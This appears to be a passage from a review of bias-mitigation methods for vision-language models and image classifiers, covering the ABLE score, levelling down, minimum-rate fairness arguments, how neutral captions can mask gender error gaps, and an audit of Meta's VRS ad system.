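Zhang and colleagues propose two evaluation protocols. The first tests whether a method trained on one photo collection also works on others. CLIP-clip halved the skew on FairFace but did not change it on FACET, whose photographs show whole bodies. The joint method lowered the skew by 63% on FairFace but by only 7% on FACET. Much of the improvement therefore disappears when the images include clothes, bodies and settings, as image search results normally do.

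The second protocol combines bias and accuracy in one score, called ABLE:

ABLE = 2 / (1 / accuracy + 1 / e^(−MaxSkew))

The ABLE score uses ImageNet accuracy as its measure of accuracy. Original CLIP has an ABLE score of 0.739, and the joint method has 0.784. A single score makes it easy to rank methods, but it can hide a large loss of accuracy. If a method eliminated the skew, ImageNet accuracy could fall from 68.3% to 58.6% without lowering the ABLE score. ImageNet accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model works equally well for men and women.

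### When every group does worse

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues documented levelling down in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), four years before Tan and colleagues found it in their benchmark. They trained image-only classifiers on CelebA with existing methods for reducing bias, including adversarial training, oversampling and penalties on the gap between genders. Averaged over 13 facial attributes, each method lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the gap narrowed because the better-served gender lost more accuracy.

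Their explanation starts from the fact that a large image classifier can label nearly all its training photographs correctly. It then makes almost no errors on them for either gender, so a penalty on the training gap has nothing to correct. On new photographs, the gap is approximately

Gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

V_A and V_B are the errors in each group that arise because the classifier learned from a limited sample. Better training data can lower them. But a method can also narrow the gap by making the classifier worse, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that gap penalties may do this by adding noise to the training updates, but they do not test this directly. Such noise differs from noise in an embedding, though both can make decisions more random.

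The argument applies to gaps in error rates, which a perfect classifier would eliminate, but not to demographic parity. It applies less clearly to edits of a pretrained CLIP model, which may never have been trained on the task's labels.

To improve accuracy instead, the researchers used an image generator to blend similar faces into new training examples. With 10,000 training photographs, adding blended faces, mostly for the gender with lower accuracy, raised that gender's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the true positive gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so anyone ranking methods by that gap would have rejected one that slightly helped the worse-served gender. This supports the researchers' recommendation to judge methods by worst-group accuracy.

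Another test used 160,000 photographs, divided into four groups by gender and correct label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy again fell, from 87.4% to 85.8%.

### Is a loss of accuracy ever acceptable?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods reach equality between groups by making every group worse off or by lowering better-served groups to the level of the worst-served. They object to treating equality as a goal that justifies such harm, and propose minimum rates for every group instead.

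Suppose a hypothetical cancer screening system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first rate to 70% would close the gap, but the system would miss 20 more of every 100 patients with cancer in that group, and nobody in the other group would benefit. Lowering the threshold for a positive result in the second group could instead raise its rate to 90%, though more healthy people would then need follow-up tests and overall accuracy might fall. In their own screening example, Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy to find more cancers, so they do not object to every loss of accuracy.

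Supporters of fairness constraints can also reply that the loss of accuracy is often small. In a loan example from *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025), the paper's method equalized the amounts lent to two groups while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which concerns property tax assessments, cites research in which more data, or corrections for bias in existing data, improved both fairness and accuracy. A small average loss of accuracy is easier to defend when an identifiable group benefits. On CelebA, however, SFID lowered accuracy for both genders, so neither benefited by that measure.

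*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that some losses are unavoidable when resources are fixed, as with a search page that has ten places. If seven places go to photographs of men and three to photographs of women, equal shares require replacing two photographs of men with photographs of women. This need not make the search worse if the new photographs match the query equally well. A captioning system has no such limit, because an accurate caption for a woman doesn't prevent an accurate caption for a man.

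*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" to a minimum rate does not specify what should reach that rate. If the requirement is that at least 80% of captions for each gender avoid the wrong gender word, a captioning system could meet it by always writing "person". The paper also warns that a minimum can permit levelling down, as long as rates stay at or above it. If a model finds 95% of male guards and 85% of female guards, a minimum of 80% would allow both rates to fall to 80%.

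One answer is to combine equality with a separate baseline for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that this makes levelling down impossible, and Tan and colleagues' no-harm condition works similarly. *OxonFair* (2024) is a software toolkit that lets developers set a minimum recall for every group, and its designers demonstrate a 70% minimum on skin images. But a constraint that holds on the data used to set it can fail on new data. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, OxonFair raised accuracy for both groups on only one of six test sets.

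### Fewer gendered words, fewer visible errors

A captioning model can narrow the gap between its error rates for women and men by naming gender less often, without becoming less accurate or less biased. Suppose it calls 10 of 100 women "man" and 2 of 100 men "woman", a gap of 8 percentage points. Developers then make it write "person" in a random half of its captions for each gender. The wrong word is now used for 5 women and 1 man, so the gap falls to 4 points. In the 50 captions per gender that still say "man" or "woman", the error rates remain 10% and 2%.

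Xiang and colleagues tested generative VLMs that received example images and captions before each test photograph. Replacing the real example images with synthetic ones reduced gender bias, but most models also named gender less often. The researchers therefore recalculated the bias using only captions that named a gender.

With eight examples that all showed women, Phi-3.5-vision's gap still fell from 2.5 points to 1.6 or 1.9, depending on the image generator. Across four models, the gap was smaller in 24 of 32 comparisons. But apart from the two Phi-3.5-vision drops, every change was less than half a point, or about five photographs per gender at most. The test therefore supports a small real effect and shows that neutral wording did not explain all of the improvement.

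This check also has a weakness, because the model's own wording determines which captions are counted. If it wrote "person" for exactly the 10 women it used to call "man", its error rate on the remaining women would drop to zero. That is an improvement if the photographs are unclear. If they clearly show women, the model is omitting the correct gender for women who don't fit its stereotype. The exclusion rule of ViD, the attention-masking method, raises the same problem. Researchers therefore need to report how often a model names gender for men and for women, separately for clear and ambiguous photographs.

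### Evidence from deployed products

There is no known audit of noise or masking in a deployed product, although companies may have run private ones. The closest evidence comes from advertising, where Meta introduced a system called VRS under a legal settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees ads for opportunities such as housing and jobs. VRS is neither a VLM nor a noise or masking method.

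*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested VRS with real ads. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. On a fixed budget, an ad that costs 10% more to show appears about 9% fewer times. The settlement's measures compare shares of the audience and set no minimum for its total size, so Meta can comply even if both men and women see fewer job ads.
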